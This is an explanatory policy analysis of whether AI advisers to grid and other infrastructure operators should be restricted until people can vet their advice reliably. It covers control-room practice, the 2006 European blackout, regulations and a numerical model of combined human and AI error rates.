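# Should AI advisers to critical infrastructure operators be restricted until people can vet their advice reliably?

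## What does an AI adviser to infrastructure operators do, and what would restricting it mean?

An AI adviser to critical infrastructure recommends or assesses actions for the people who run electricity grids, water works, railways and similar systems, but cannot carry those actions out. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. The operator is the person on shift who runs such a system, and the utility or owner is the company behind it. Since an adviser cannot act, the usual safeguard against its mistakes is vetting, in which a person checks the advice before acting on it. One proposal is to withhold AI advice on important live decisions until tests show that vetting works.

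### The control room and the equipment

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes operators' work from inside RTE, the company that runs France's long-distance, high-voltage electricity grid. Operators watch the flows on the lines, fit planned maintenance around them and, above all, prevent blackouts. When a line carries too much power, they can reroute it by changing which lines connect to which, alter what power stations produce, cut consumption by a few per cent or draw on batteries. They look for a remedy mostly by hand and from experience, then test it in a simulation tool before they act. An operator who moves to an unfamiliar part of the grid can need months to learn it.

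Operators run physical equipment through operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control it. Engineers commonly sort this technology with the Purdue model, which ranks devices and networks by their distance from the physical process. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in the US and six other countries, places AI on the same scale.

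| Purdue level | What sits there | Typical uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators that move things | None directly; the devices supply data for training |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process | Lightweight models that spot anomalies or balance load |
| 2: local supervision | Control software and the operator's displays for one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
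| 3: site-wide supervision | Monitoring and support for a whole site or region, with archives of past readings | Maintenance prediction; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems and company-wide analysis | Workflow, analysis of exported data; most language models |

Advice to operators enters mainly at level 3. An operator who accepts it sends a command down the levels to move a switch at level 0. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are mostly used at levels 4 and 5, and may work on data that the owner has exported from the control network. This arrangement protects the equipment from intruders, but the exported data can lag behind the plant's current state.

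### Four kinds of advice, and direct control

CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out in a workshop report that infrastructure companies have used AI for prediction and anomaly detection for years, mainly in cyber defence and business functions. Chatbots and AI agents are newer. The form of the output matters more for vetting than the technique, and there are four main forms.

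An AI adviser can summarise alarms. Marot and colleagues describe operators facing dozens of screens with little indication of what to do, so a short list of what needs attention is appealing. But summaries typically err by leaving something out, and operators can hardly vet an alarm they aren't shown. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other available evidence, also includes people's tendency not to act when the machine doesn't flag a problem.

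An adviser can forecast demand, wind output or the load on a power line. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, discusses both forecasts and real-time recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Forecasts are the easiest of the four to grade because the real figure arrives a few hours later, though that is too late for the decision that relied on the forecast.

An adviser goes a step further when it ranks or lists options. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) describes a method that computes a set of switching plans for a 24-hour period. Each plan is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. The operator chooses among them by deciding how much extra switching a wider safety margin is worth, but the plans account only for the objectives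 included in the method.

Finally, an adviser can recommend a single course of action. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model trained to recommend which lines to disconnect during a public safety power shutoff, when a utility cuts power to some lines to lower the risk of wildfire. Because the model produces a structured list of actions, the list can be verified before anyone carries it out.

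These forms of advice overlap. An operator with an hour to spare can compare the entries in a ranked list, but for one with only a few minutes, the top entry is close to a single recommendation.

Direct control removes the operator's decision. The controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) runs on a simulated grid, uses its own simulation to look a short way ahead, and selects switching and generation changes itself. CISA and its partners urge caution with systems that influence control directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. With an adviser, operators have time between the output and the action, though sometimes not much.

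### Four minutes and an overloaded line

Suppose a storm knocks out one of two parallel power lines that feed a city. Electricity divides among all available paths according to their electrical properties, so much of the lost line's flow shifts at once to the surviving line and pushes it past its thermal limit. The conductor heats and sags, and if the overload persists, automatic protection will disconnect that line as well. The operator has four minutes to act, and the AI adviser recommends joining two busbars (the heavy conductors to which lines connect inside a substation) so that part of the flow moves to a third line.

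Four minutes is a realistic figure. PJM runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, and its transmission rules, *Manual 03* (2026), require dispatchers to bring a line back below its highest emergency rating within five minutes and below the next rating down within fifteen. ISO New England's *Operating Procedure No. 19* (2025) has a similar five-minute limit, called the Drastic Action Limit. Allowing a minute for the alarm and the adviser's calculation leaves four. If nothing gentler works in time, the operator has to shed load, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to protect the rest, so rejecting the advice also carries a risk.

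To vet the recommendation properly, the operator would first confirm the overload by checking the reading against the meter at the far end of the line and making sure the limit on the screen is correct. (When PJM and a line's owner disagree about a limit, PJM uses the lower value until they agree.) The operator would then check the adviser's model of the network against the outage log, or call the substation, because a breaker that the model shows as available may be out for maintenance. Next, the operator would need a load-flow calculation, which shows how power will divide over the lines once the switch has moved, to determine whether the action will lower the flow on the overloaded line.

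An operator who switches equipment to relieve one line also has to simulate the failure of other lines after the switching, because transmission companies work to the N-1 criterion, which requires the system to survive the loss of any single element. ISO New England normally allows such switching only if documented studies have shown that it reliably relieves the specific condition without removing protection from another part of the grid, and if every transmission operator concerned agrees. An action that software has just found may well have no such study. In an emergency, companies may open a line without a prior study if doing so would clearly help, but only to avoid harsher measures.

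All these checks need information that does not come from the adviser. Asking it for an explanation yields more of its own output. A separate simulation tool is better, but if both programs use the same faulty measurement, their agreement is little evidence that the advice is right. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to compare AI output with readings from other sensors, such as voltage or temperature, and with what people can see and hear.

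A very similar event happened in Germany, without any AI. According to *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, a report by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's transmission companies, the grid operator E.ON Netz had switched off a double-circuit line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. Flow rose on another line, between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf, and passed the warning level of the neighbouring operator, RWE, between 22:05 and 22:07. At 22:08 RWE phoned to ask for urgent action. E.ON Netz staff estimated from experience that joining two busbars at Landesbergen would cut the current by about 80 amperes. They joined them at 22:10 without a load-flow calculation or further contact with RWE, and the current instead rose by 67 amperes. The line tripped, others followed in a cascade, the European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost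 power.

Two of the checks above bear directly on that failure. A load-flow calculation should have exposed the wrong sign, since investigators' simulations later reproduced the increase. The protection settings also differed at the two ends of the line, which would trip at 2,100 amperes at RWE's end and 3,000 at E.ON Netz's. E.ON Netz told investigators that its dispatchers did not know the lower figure. RWE had supplied it years before and had mentioned the settings by telephone that evening, so independent information was available but did not enter the decision.

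*Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) calls it impractical for an operator to evaluate and select among thousands of candidate configurations in real time. That is a large part of why an adviser is attractive, but it also means that even a careful operator can test only the action on offer and cannot repeat the search that produced it. Four minutes of vetting can establish at most that the action is safe, not that it was the best one available.

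### What the proposal would forbid

Under the proposal, no AI adviser may give an operator advice on a consequential live decision until evidence shows that operators vet such advice well enough to meet a standard set in advance. A decision is consequential if getting it wrong could interrupt supply, damage major equipment or endanger people. It is live if the operator is about to act on running equipment, which excludes training, next-day planning and the study of past events. The rule plainly covers ranked options and single recommendations. Forecasts and alarm summaries mostly fall outside it, though a regulator would have to decide whether it covers a summary written for one particular decision.

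The condition that people can vet advice reliably concerns the operators as much as the software. A control room might pass with one AI adviser and fail with another, or pass when operators have thirty minutes to check the advice and fail when they have four. The rule would need numerical thresholds to mean anything, though choosing them is a separate problem.

Other rules could govern the same adviser, and in argument people easily slide from one to another.

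| Rule | In the overloaded-line case | What would change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction until vetting is reliable | The operator gets no AI recommendation for now | Evidence that operators catch enough wrong advice |
| Permanent ban | The operator never gets one | Only a repeal of the ban |
| Licence | The operator gets one if a regulator has approved the adviser | Whatever the regulator chooses to test, often the product alone |
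| Limit on scope | The operator gets none if the limit excludes emergency switching, but may get next-day plans | A redrawing of the boundary |
| Human approval only | The recommendation appears and the operator must accept it before anything moves | Nothing; the rule contains no test |

A licence comes closest to the proposal, and would in effect implement it if the regulator tested operators together with the adviser. Most product approval checks whether the tool performs well, not whether people notice when it does not. The rule requiring human approval is the weakest of the five because it guarantees only that a person presses the button. The staff at Landesbergen had full authority over the switch, and the safeguard failed because nobody ran the calculation.

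### Where the disagreement lies

Supporters and opponents of the restriction can agree on everything so far and still part ways over three questions.

The case for restriction depends on how well operators vet advice. Restriction is hardly needed if they reliably reject the busbar action when it would raise the current, but if they accept most of what appears on the screen, human approval gives little protection. Operators also need to accept correct advice, because one who rejects every recommendation catches every error but gets no benefit from the adviser.

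Without AI advice, operators in 2006 relied on an experienced guess, which was wrong. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of research on switching, cites a 2016 study of the PJM grid by Balasubramanian and colleagues, in which computed switching remedies outperformed those based on operators' prior knowledge and offline studies. Even if some of its errors go undetected, an AI adviser could leave the grid safer than unaided judgement would, provided those errors are rare enough. But utilities have other alternatives to AI advice, such as preparing switching plans in advance, using conventional optimisation software that involves no machine learning, or shedding load earlier.

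It may be hard to establish that people can vet an AI adviser's advice reliably. A good adviser rarely makes serious mistakes, so ordinary operation gives few chances to see whether anyone catches them. Trials can add more chances with seeded errors, which are pieces of wrong advice inserted on purpose, but operators may be more alert in a simulator than on a real night shift. Vendors also replace their models, and a new version can make different mistakes from the ones operators learned to spot. If no affordable trial can satisfy the standard, the restriction amounts to a permanent ban, and its supporters would have to defend it as one.

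## Is such advice already restricted?

Such advice is mostly unrestricted. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule requiring proof that people can vet AI advice before operators receive it. A grid company in either place could show an operator the busbar recommendation now, subject to the reliability and safety rules that already govern its control room. The related measures are voluntary guidance, a European law whose relevant part starts to apply in December 2027, two failed Californian bills, some older rules on control rooms and cockpits, and the terms on which AI developers supply their models.

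Most of these rules call for some form of human oversight. But a rule can require that a person be free to refuse the advice, yet not require evidence that people do refuse it when it is wrong. Only a rule that requires such evidence would have the same effect as the proposed restriction.

### Voluntary guidance from the security agencies

CISA and its partner agencies, including Australia's ASD, gave the firmest official warning in their December 2025 guidance, writing that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and note that language models can produce plausible but false statements.

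It is unclear whether the warning covers an AI adviser, since the operator makes the final decision. But the agencies also list harms that can result when false information reaches decision makers, including unsafe operating conditions and damaged equipment. The warning seems to mean that an operator should not rely on a language model alone for a safety decision, but the agencies do not tell owners to keep such models out of the control room. The warning also refers specifically to language models, so it applies less strongly to an optimiser that searches for switching plans by other methods.

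For systems that only make recommendations, the agencies suggest putting those recommendations through the owner's existing change-management process, the review and sign-off that come before a change to equipment. That works for a recommendation to replace a bearing next month but is little help to an operator who has four minutes to relieve pressure in a line.

The agencies also want owners to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. They leave the values to each owner. Such a threshold is based on the adviser's performance and not on how well people check its advice, so an adviser could meet the threshold while operators accepted every one of its rare mistakes. The fallback also depends on people who can work without the adviser, and the agencies warn in the same guidance that heavy reliance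 on AI can erode the manual skills they would need.

In a worked example in the guidance, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Its targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in overall equipment effectiveness, and it requires false alarms to be rare. It sets no target for how often maintenance staff should recognise a wrong prediction.

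Some of the agencies' other guidance would help with vetting. They advise owners to learn how often a system gives false alarms and misses real faults, to log its inputs and outputs, and to test it away from live equipment first. They want contracts to require vendors to disclose any sign that a product can give improper advice, and to let owners switch off AI features. They also suggest that operators ask for explanations of AI outputs, but say it is an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for operational technology. Every action under the document is voluntary, according to its disclaimer.

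### What the EU's AI Act requires of a high-risk system

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act creates legal duties for uses of AI that it treats as high-risk. Under point 2 of Annex III, these include AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A company may sell or use such a system once it meets the Act's requirements. This looks rather like the proposed restriction, which would also bar use until a standard is met, but the two standards measure different things.

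Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. A separate article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

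A strict regulator might read the word "effectively" in Article 14 together with the Act's requirement that providers test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, and ask for a trial in which operators face wrong advice. But Article 14 doesn't mention such a trial or specify what share of errors people must catch. Requiring awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, because an operator can know about the bias and still accept the system's first suggestion when tired. A provider could plausibly claim compliance by pointing to a training module, an on-screen warning and a reject button. Providers of infrastructure systems also assess their own compliance, without an outside body.

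The same article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article has no equivalent rule for critical infrastructure such as power lines. Even the two-person rule sets only the number of checkers, not how many errors they must catch, but it at least defines what the check consists of.

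The European Commission has promised separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, according to the general part of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Those guidelines could explain what effective oversight means for an adviser.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI inside products already covered by their own EU safety legislation, such as machinery, to August 2028.

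Older systems may stay exempt for longer. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission's draft still gives August 2026 as the cut-off for this exemption, while the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) gives 2 December 2027. On the firm's reading, a private utility that installs an adviser in the autumn of 2027 could run it outside Article 14 until the vendor significantly changes its design. How long the exemption lasts could therefore depend on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

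### Does an adviser to operators count as high-risk?

The duties reach an adviser only if it is a "safety component", and a program that recommends switching is not an obvious example. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, published on 19 May 2026, has a separate chapter on infrastructure. The consultation closed on 23 June. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. No final version seems to have appeared. The Commission's online help page, *Critical Infrastructure*, repeats the chapter's examples and still sends readers to the draft.

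Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk only if it performs a safety function, meaning an action that keeps equipment out of a dangerous state. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would injure people or damage property. The Commission lists six such functions, including detecting dangerous situations, preventing harm, limiting it and supervising another safety system. The draft excludes systems that only support, inform, organise or optimise. The owner must also be a company that a member state has designated as a critical entity under a separate EU directive, so the same software can be high-risk at one utility but not at another. Designations can be confidential, but a utility can require a compliant product in its purchasing terms without revealing its status.

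Some of the Commission's examples for electricity are hard to tell apart, though it classifies them differently. It counts as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures. That sounds very much like an AI adviser. But the Commission excludes a system that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, on the ground that it only enriches the decision. It also excludes a system that warns a control centre of a coming outage so that the operator can switch loads in time, and an assistant whose recommendations predict energy consumption.

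The Commission's reasoning is open to challenge on two points. It says that, in general, human involvement has no effect on whether a use is high-risk, yet it excludes the outage-warning system partly because that system does not act by itself. It also reasons that a false warning creates no outage. The warning itself does not, but the operator may switch loads in response, and the staff at Landesbergen caused a cascade with that kind of precaution. In the same draft, the Commission excludes forecasts of grid imbalance because it finds no direct link between the system and the harm, although it concedes that a faulty forecast can affect grid stability.

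*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, supports a broader reading of "safety component". It says a system can qualify because of its purpose or, whatever its purpose, because its failure would endanger health, safety or property. An adviser whose bad recommendation could black out a hospital might qualify on the second ground. However, the infrastructure chapter counts a system as a safety component only if it performs one of the six safety functions, which seems to rule out the second ground for the grid.

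Under the current draft, the busbar adviser probably falls outside the high-risk category, especially if its vendor describes it as decision support. The Commission tells companies to consider whether an independent backup could prevent the damage. The overloaded line's automatic protection is such a backup, even though tripping the line can start a blackout. The test is about damage to equipment and injury to people, and the loss of supply itself counts for little. But a vendor could not be sure its product would fall outside the category, because the high-risk example on load distribution and grid stability closely resembles it.

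The rules differ for other sectors. The draft treats a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as high-risk. It even treats a live translation tool for transport staff as high-risk, because clear communication contributes to safety. Annex III doesn't cover AI safety components in nuclear energy production, since separate treaties and laws govern them. Rail and aviation systems may instead come under the Act's rules on regulated products.

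### California's two bills

California's Senate Bill 833 would have gone further than the federal agencies' voluntary advice by requiring a person to approve actions that AI proposed for critical infrastructure. It would have allowed periodic human review instead where approving each action would be too disruptive. The bill stopped in committee in August 2026.

Requiring a named person to approve each action keeps that person answerable for it and prevents an owner from gradually giving the AI direct control without deciding to. The main objection is delay, because some automated responses, such as isolating a fault or blocking an intruder, are useful only if they happen faster than a person can approve them. Periodic review avoids this delay, but reviewers then find mistakes only after the equipment has moved.

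For an AI adviser the bill would have changed very little, because the operator already has to approve whatever it recommends.

Senate Bill 1011 was more substantive. It would have set standards for AI in critical infrastructure, imposed staffing requirements for human review, and created a power to prohibit a model. In May 2026 it went to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote. Both bills lapsed when the two-year legislative session ended on 30 November, so any successor has to start again.

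The staffing provision addresses a weakness in human approval. In the overloaded-line case, the operator has to read meters, consult the outage log and run a simulation while other alarms arrive, and a second person could do half of that work. The power to prohibit a model would also have let the state act on bad results. But a small water company may not have the money for extra staff, and a sudden prohibition could take a tool away from many control rooms at once, including some where operators use it well. State standards might also overlap with the rules that already govern the interstate grid. Even with full staffing, reviewers can still miss errors. SB 1011 could have become a version of the proposed restriction if its standards had included a test of how operators perform with the adviser, but staffing levels alone would not have provided that test.

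### Grid, nuclear and aviation regulators

NERC writes the mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid. Its white paper on AI in real-time operations creates no obligations, but its training standard, PER-005, is binding and may matter more. PER-005 requires each grid company to list the real-time tasks that reliability depends on and to verify that its operators can perform them. If a company put vetting AI switching advice on the list, it would have to verify that skill too. However, each company writes its own list, and the standard doesn't specify how many wrong recommendations an operator must catch.

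Nuclear regulation comes closest to requiring proof, and its rules long predate today's AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for reviewing control-room designs, NUREG-0711 (2012), calls for "integrated system validation", in which operating crews work through scenarios in a realistic simulator, including failures of instruments and displays. The applicant has to show that people, procedures and equipment together keep the plant safe.

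The same method could test an adviser by giving the crew a recommendation that rests on a failed sensor and observing how they respond. The guide does not specifically require that scenario, and it leaves applicants to propose their own performance measures and criteria. Testing a few crews in a few scenarios would also provide little evidence about rare errors. Still, the guide makes crew performance part of the evidence, which neither Article 14 nor the Californian bills clearly do.

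Nuclear regulators have been more tentative about AI itself. In 2024 the US, British and Canadian regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets out principles, such as considering how people will work with the system, but adds no new requirement that crews pass a test of how well they can vet an AI's advice.

Aviation has comparable rules for the cockpit. US and European certification rules for large aeroplanes require equipment that lets a trained crew do its tasks safely and, as far as practicable, manage the errors that can be expected in service. Manufacturers commonly test the equipment with pilots in simulators to support their claim that it complies. EASA, the European regulator, has been developing guidance that grades AI systems by how much authority they have relative to the human.

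The AI Act will also affect aviation indirectly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the part of the amending law on aviation and machinery, requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight (Article 14), into account when it makes certain detailed rules for AI safety components. Aviation could therefore have Article 14's wording as well as its existing practice of testing crews, which together would be stricter than what electricity has.

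### The terms set by AI developers

A utility that builds an adviser on a commercial language model also accepts the developer's conditions. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, without human review. An AI adviser easily meets this condition because an operator reviews its recommendations, and the policy sets no standard for the quality of that review.

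Meta's 2024 acceptable use policy for its Llama 3 models prohibits using them to operate critical infrastructure, which it lists among the uses that risk death or injury. It is debatable whether this covers advising an operator. If it does, the ban applies even when people can vet the advice reliably, because the policy has no exception for vetted advice. Meta would also have trouble discovering a breach, since anyone can download the models' weights and a utility can run them on its own computers.

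Such terms also matter in Europe. Under the European Commission's draft, a general-purpose system may count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service will not help a provider that promotes them in its advertising. A utility that gives a high-risk purpose to a general-purpose model that was not high-risk can itself acquire the provider's duties, including the duty to design for effective oversight. This could happen to a utility whose control-room team connects a chatbot to live grid data as an experiment, if the use counts as a safety component at all.

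### Presence or proof

The table shows whether each measure requires proof that the human check works or only requires a human to be present.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of people | Proof that the check works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from CISA and partners | Voluntary | Involvement in critical decisions, with training | No; its fallback thresholds measure the AI's output |
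| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted; applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 | Ability to understand, reject and stop the system; awareness of automation bias | Not expressly; "effectively" leaves room for a strict reading |
| SB 833 | Lapsed | Approval, or periodic review | No |
| SB 1011 | Lapsed | Enough staff to review | Not through staffing; its standards might have required it |
| NERC white paper | Not binding | Nothing enforceable | No |
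| NERC training standard PER-005 | Binding | Ability to perform listed tasks | Only if the company lists vetting as a task |
| US nuclear control-room guide | Guidance for the regulator's reviews | Safe performance by crews in a simulator | Yes for the control room as a whole; wrong AI advice is not a required scenario |
| Cockpit certification rules | Binding for large aeroplanes | Safe use of equipment and management of errors | Partly; they cover cockpits, not infrastructure control rooms |
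| OpenAI's usage policies (2025) | Contract term | Human review | No |
| Meta's Llama 3 policy (2024) | Licence term | Nothing; it prohibits operation outright | No; proof would not lift the prohibition |

The measures that come closest to requiring proof apply to all kinds of equipment and come from industries that already put crews in simulators. The measures written for AI mostly describe what a person must be able to do. A regulator could turn these into a test without a new legal principle by requiring the simulator trial that nuclear applicants already know and adding wrong advice to the scenarios. It would then have to decide how many of those errors an operator may miss, and none of these documents gives a number.

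## What would reliable vetting mean in numbers?

To supply the missing number, a regulator would first have to decide what to measure. The miss rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, would not be enough on its own. At a miss rate of 50%, an adviser could make a control room safer or more dangerous, depending on how often it is wrong and how well operators decide without it.

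### The combined error rate

A simple model needs four rates. The adviser error rate, *p*, is the share of consequential recommendations that are wrong. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of correct recommendations that the operator turns down. The unaided error rate, *h*, is the share of the same decisions that operators get wrong without the adviser. The values below are illustrative and do not describe any actual control room.

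Suppose first that the recommendation is wrong, which happens with probability *p*. The operator accepts it with probability *m*, and the decision is then wrong. Otherwise the operator rejects it, decides alone and errs at rate *h*. Now suppose the recommendation is right. Accepting it gives a right decision, but with probability *r* the operator rejects it, decides alone and again errs at rate *h*. Adding the branches gives the error rate of operator and adviser together:

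combined error rate = *p*[*m* + (1 − *m*)*h*] + (1 − *p*)*rh*

An operator who accepts everything has the adviser's error rate, *p*, and one who rejects everything is back at *h*.

The formula assumes that an operator who rejects advice then errs at rate *h*, the same rate as with no adviser. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues make a similar assumption in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), where they model a person who either accepts a recommendation or solves the problem alone. This assumption is strong, and some of the results below change without it.

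With *h* = 3%, *r* = 10% and *m* = 50%, unaided operators make 30 errors in 1,000 decisions. An adviser that is wrong 2% of the time gives 20 wrong recommendations. Operators accept 10 of these and reject 10. They also reject 98 of the 980 correct ones, so they decide alone 108 times and get about 3 of those decisions wrong. The total is about 13 errors, less than half the unaided number, even though operators catch only half of the adviser's mistakes.

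| Adviser error rate | Combined error rate (unaided: 3%) | Break-even miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3% | None; even 100% is acceptable |
| 5% | 2.9% | 53% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 25% |

The last column shows the highest miss rate at which the control room does no worse than it would without the adviser. It follows from comparing two groups of decisions. The adviser does harm when an operator accepts wrong advice on a decision they would have got right alone, which happens in a share *pm*(1 − *h*) of cases. It helps when an operator accepts correct advice on a decision they would have got wrong, a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*h*. Setting the two equal gives:

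break-even miss rate = *h*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *h*)]

If an adviser's error rate is 10%, operators would have to catch about three-quarters of its wrong recommendations to match their unaided record. If its error rate is below about 2.7%, using the adviser lowers the average error rate even if operators never catch a mistake.

These thresholds depend heavily on *h*, which a utility may not know well. If unaided operators err on 1% of decisions instead of 3%, the break-even miss rate for the adviser that is wrong 2% of the time is about 45%. A control room that misses half of that adviser's errors is then slightly worse off using it.

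### Counting some errors as worse

So far every wrong decision has counted the same, which is hard to defend when one mistake delays maintenance and another blacks out a city. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compare people with automation by expected value. Their method requires the rates of missed failures and false alarms for each, the losses from wrong decisions and the gains from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure.

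Suppose an accepted wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as an ordinary error. With the adviser that is wrong 2% of the time, the 10 accepted mistakes per 1,000 decisions count as 50, and the other 3 errors count as 3. The weighted total is about 5.3%, compared with 3% for unaided operators, so the adviser increases overall harm even though it more than halves the number of errors.

The conclusion reverses at a ratio of about 2.7, where the weighted total equals the unaided figure. At a ratio of five, the break-even miss rate is about 27% for the adviser that is wrong 2% of the time, 10% for one that is wrong 5% of the time, and 5% for one that is wrong 10% of the time.

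A ratio like that may be plausible, because an operator working alone may lean towards familiar, modest actions, while an optimiser can propose a combination of switches that nobody has studied. Mistakes that many utilities share could be worse still. But the disastrous switching at Landesbergen was an unaided error. The origin of an error is only a rough guide to its severity, so a proper calculation would weight every wrong decision, aided or unaided, by its consequences.

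### Why adviser and operator err together

Vetting works best when the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's, but in a control room they will often be related. A stuck meter can mislead both. Some situations are also hard for both, such as a storm that takes out several lines at once and leaves the grid in an arrangement that neither past data nor experience covers.

The formula doesn't show this because it uses a single average for *h*. Suppose the adviser is wrong 5% of the time, and unaided operators would err on 30% of those decisions. For their average to stay at 3%, they must err on only about 1.6% of the rest. The combined error rate then rises from 2.9% to 3.4%, and the adviser goes from slightly helpful to slightly harmful, although the average accuracy of the adviser and the unaided operators hasn't changed. The adviser is right mostly where the operators would have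 been right anyway. This calculation keeps the miss rate at 50%, but operators would probably miss more than that on the hard cases.

Engineers see the same effect in backup equipment. Littlewood shows in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that when the chance of failure varies with operating conditions, a system with redundant components is less reliable than it would be if those components failed independently.

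*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this reasoning to software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. In its worked example, which uses invented but realistic numbers, a tenth of cancers are difficult cases. The software misses 41% of these and 7% of the easy ones, and reader and software together miss 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cases tenfold lowers the combined figure only to 18.7%, because readers catch most of those cancers whether or not the software marks them. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. The vendor of an AI adviser could likewise report a much lower error rate after improving its advice on routine decisions, with little effect on how often operators and the adviser together get decisions wrong.

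Evidence from other fields suggests that people's and models' errors overlap only in part. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares panels of three people with language models on questions about AI safety and finds a correlation of 0.41 between their errors, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 complete overlap. The correlation between two different models was 0.60, which is a reason to prefer a human check to a second model. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also finds that human and model errors are correlated, and that instructing the model to think differently from people does not reliably change this. Neither setting has a shared meter that could fail and mislead both the person and the model, so errors could overlap more in a control room.

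### A checker with a 1% failure rate

Nuclear engineers have had a rule of thumb for this problem for over four decades. Swain and Guttmann's (1980) *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* starts from *N*, the rate at which a person would fail at a task considered in isolation, and estimates how likely that person is to fail once the previous person or step has failed. If the two failures are independent, the probability is still *N*, but the handbook calls independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual". The three intermediate levels of dependence raise the probability by about 5%, 15% and 50% of the distance from *N* to certain failure.

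The handbook is about people checking other people. If its formulas also held for an operator checking an AI adviser, they would give the miss rate. The table applies them to a checker with a nominal failure rate of 1%. Its last column puts the resulting miss rate into the combined formula, assuming that the adviser is wrong 10% of the time and that *h* and *r* are as before.

| Dependence | Formula | Miss rate if *N* = 1% | Combined error rate (unaided: 3%) |
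|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 1% | 0.7% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 6% | 1.1% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 15% | 2.0% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 50.5% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10.3% |

The operator's skill is the same in every row. If a utility tested its operators on separate problems, found a 1% failure rate and assumed independence, it would expect an excellent result. If dependence were in fact high, the result would be nearly twice as bad as having no adviser.

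Which row applies depends on how the operator checks the advice. Swain and Guttmann give the example of someone checking the arithmetic in their own tax return. If they add a column of figures again in the same direction, the second attempt is highly dependent on the first. If they add it in the other direction, it is much less dependent, though they can still misread a 3 as an 8 both times. Rerunning a load-flow calculation on the adviser's own network model resembles adding in the same direction again, and telephoning the substation is closer to adding in the other direction.

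They also describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque in a separate set of procedures, then watch a worker tighten a part. In practice, the inspector asked the worker what the torque should be, watched for a moment and approved the work. An analyst who made the usual assumption that the inspection caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the risk tenfold. An operator who vets a recommendation by reading the adviser's explanation is doing much the same thing as that inspector.

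According to the handbook, dependence grows as two tasks come closer in time, place and function. Receiving a switching recommendation and vetting it are close in all three ways when an operator judges it within minutes, on the same screens and from the same data. A miss rate near 50% would then be unsurprising, though that figure is a judgement rather than a measurement.

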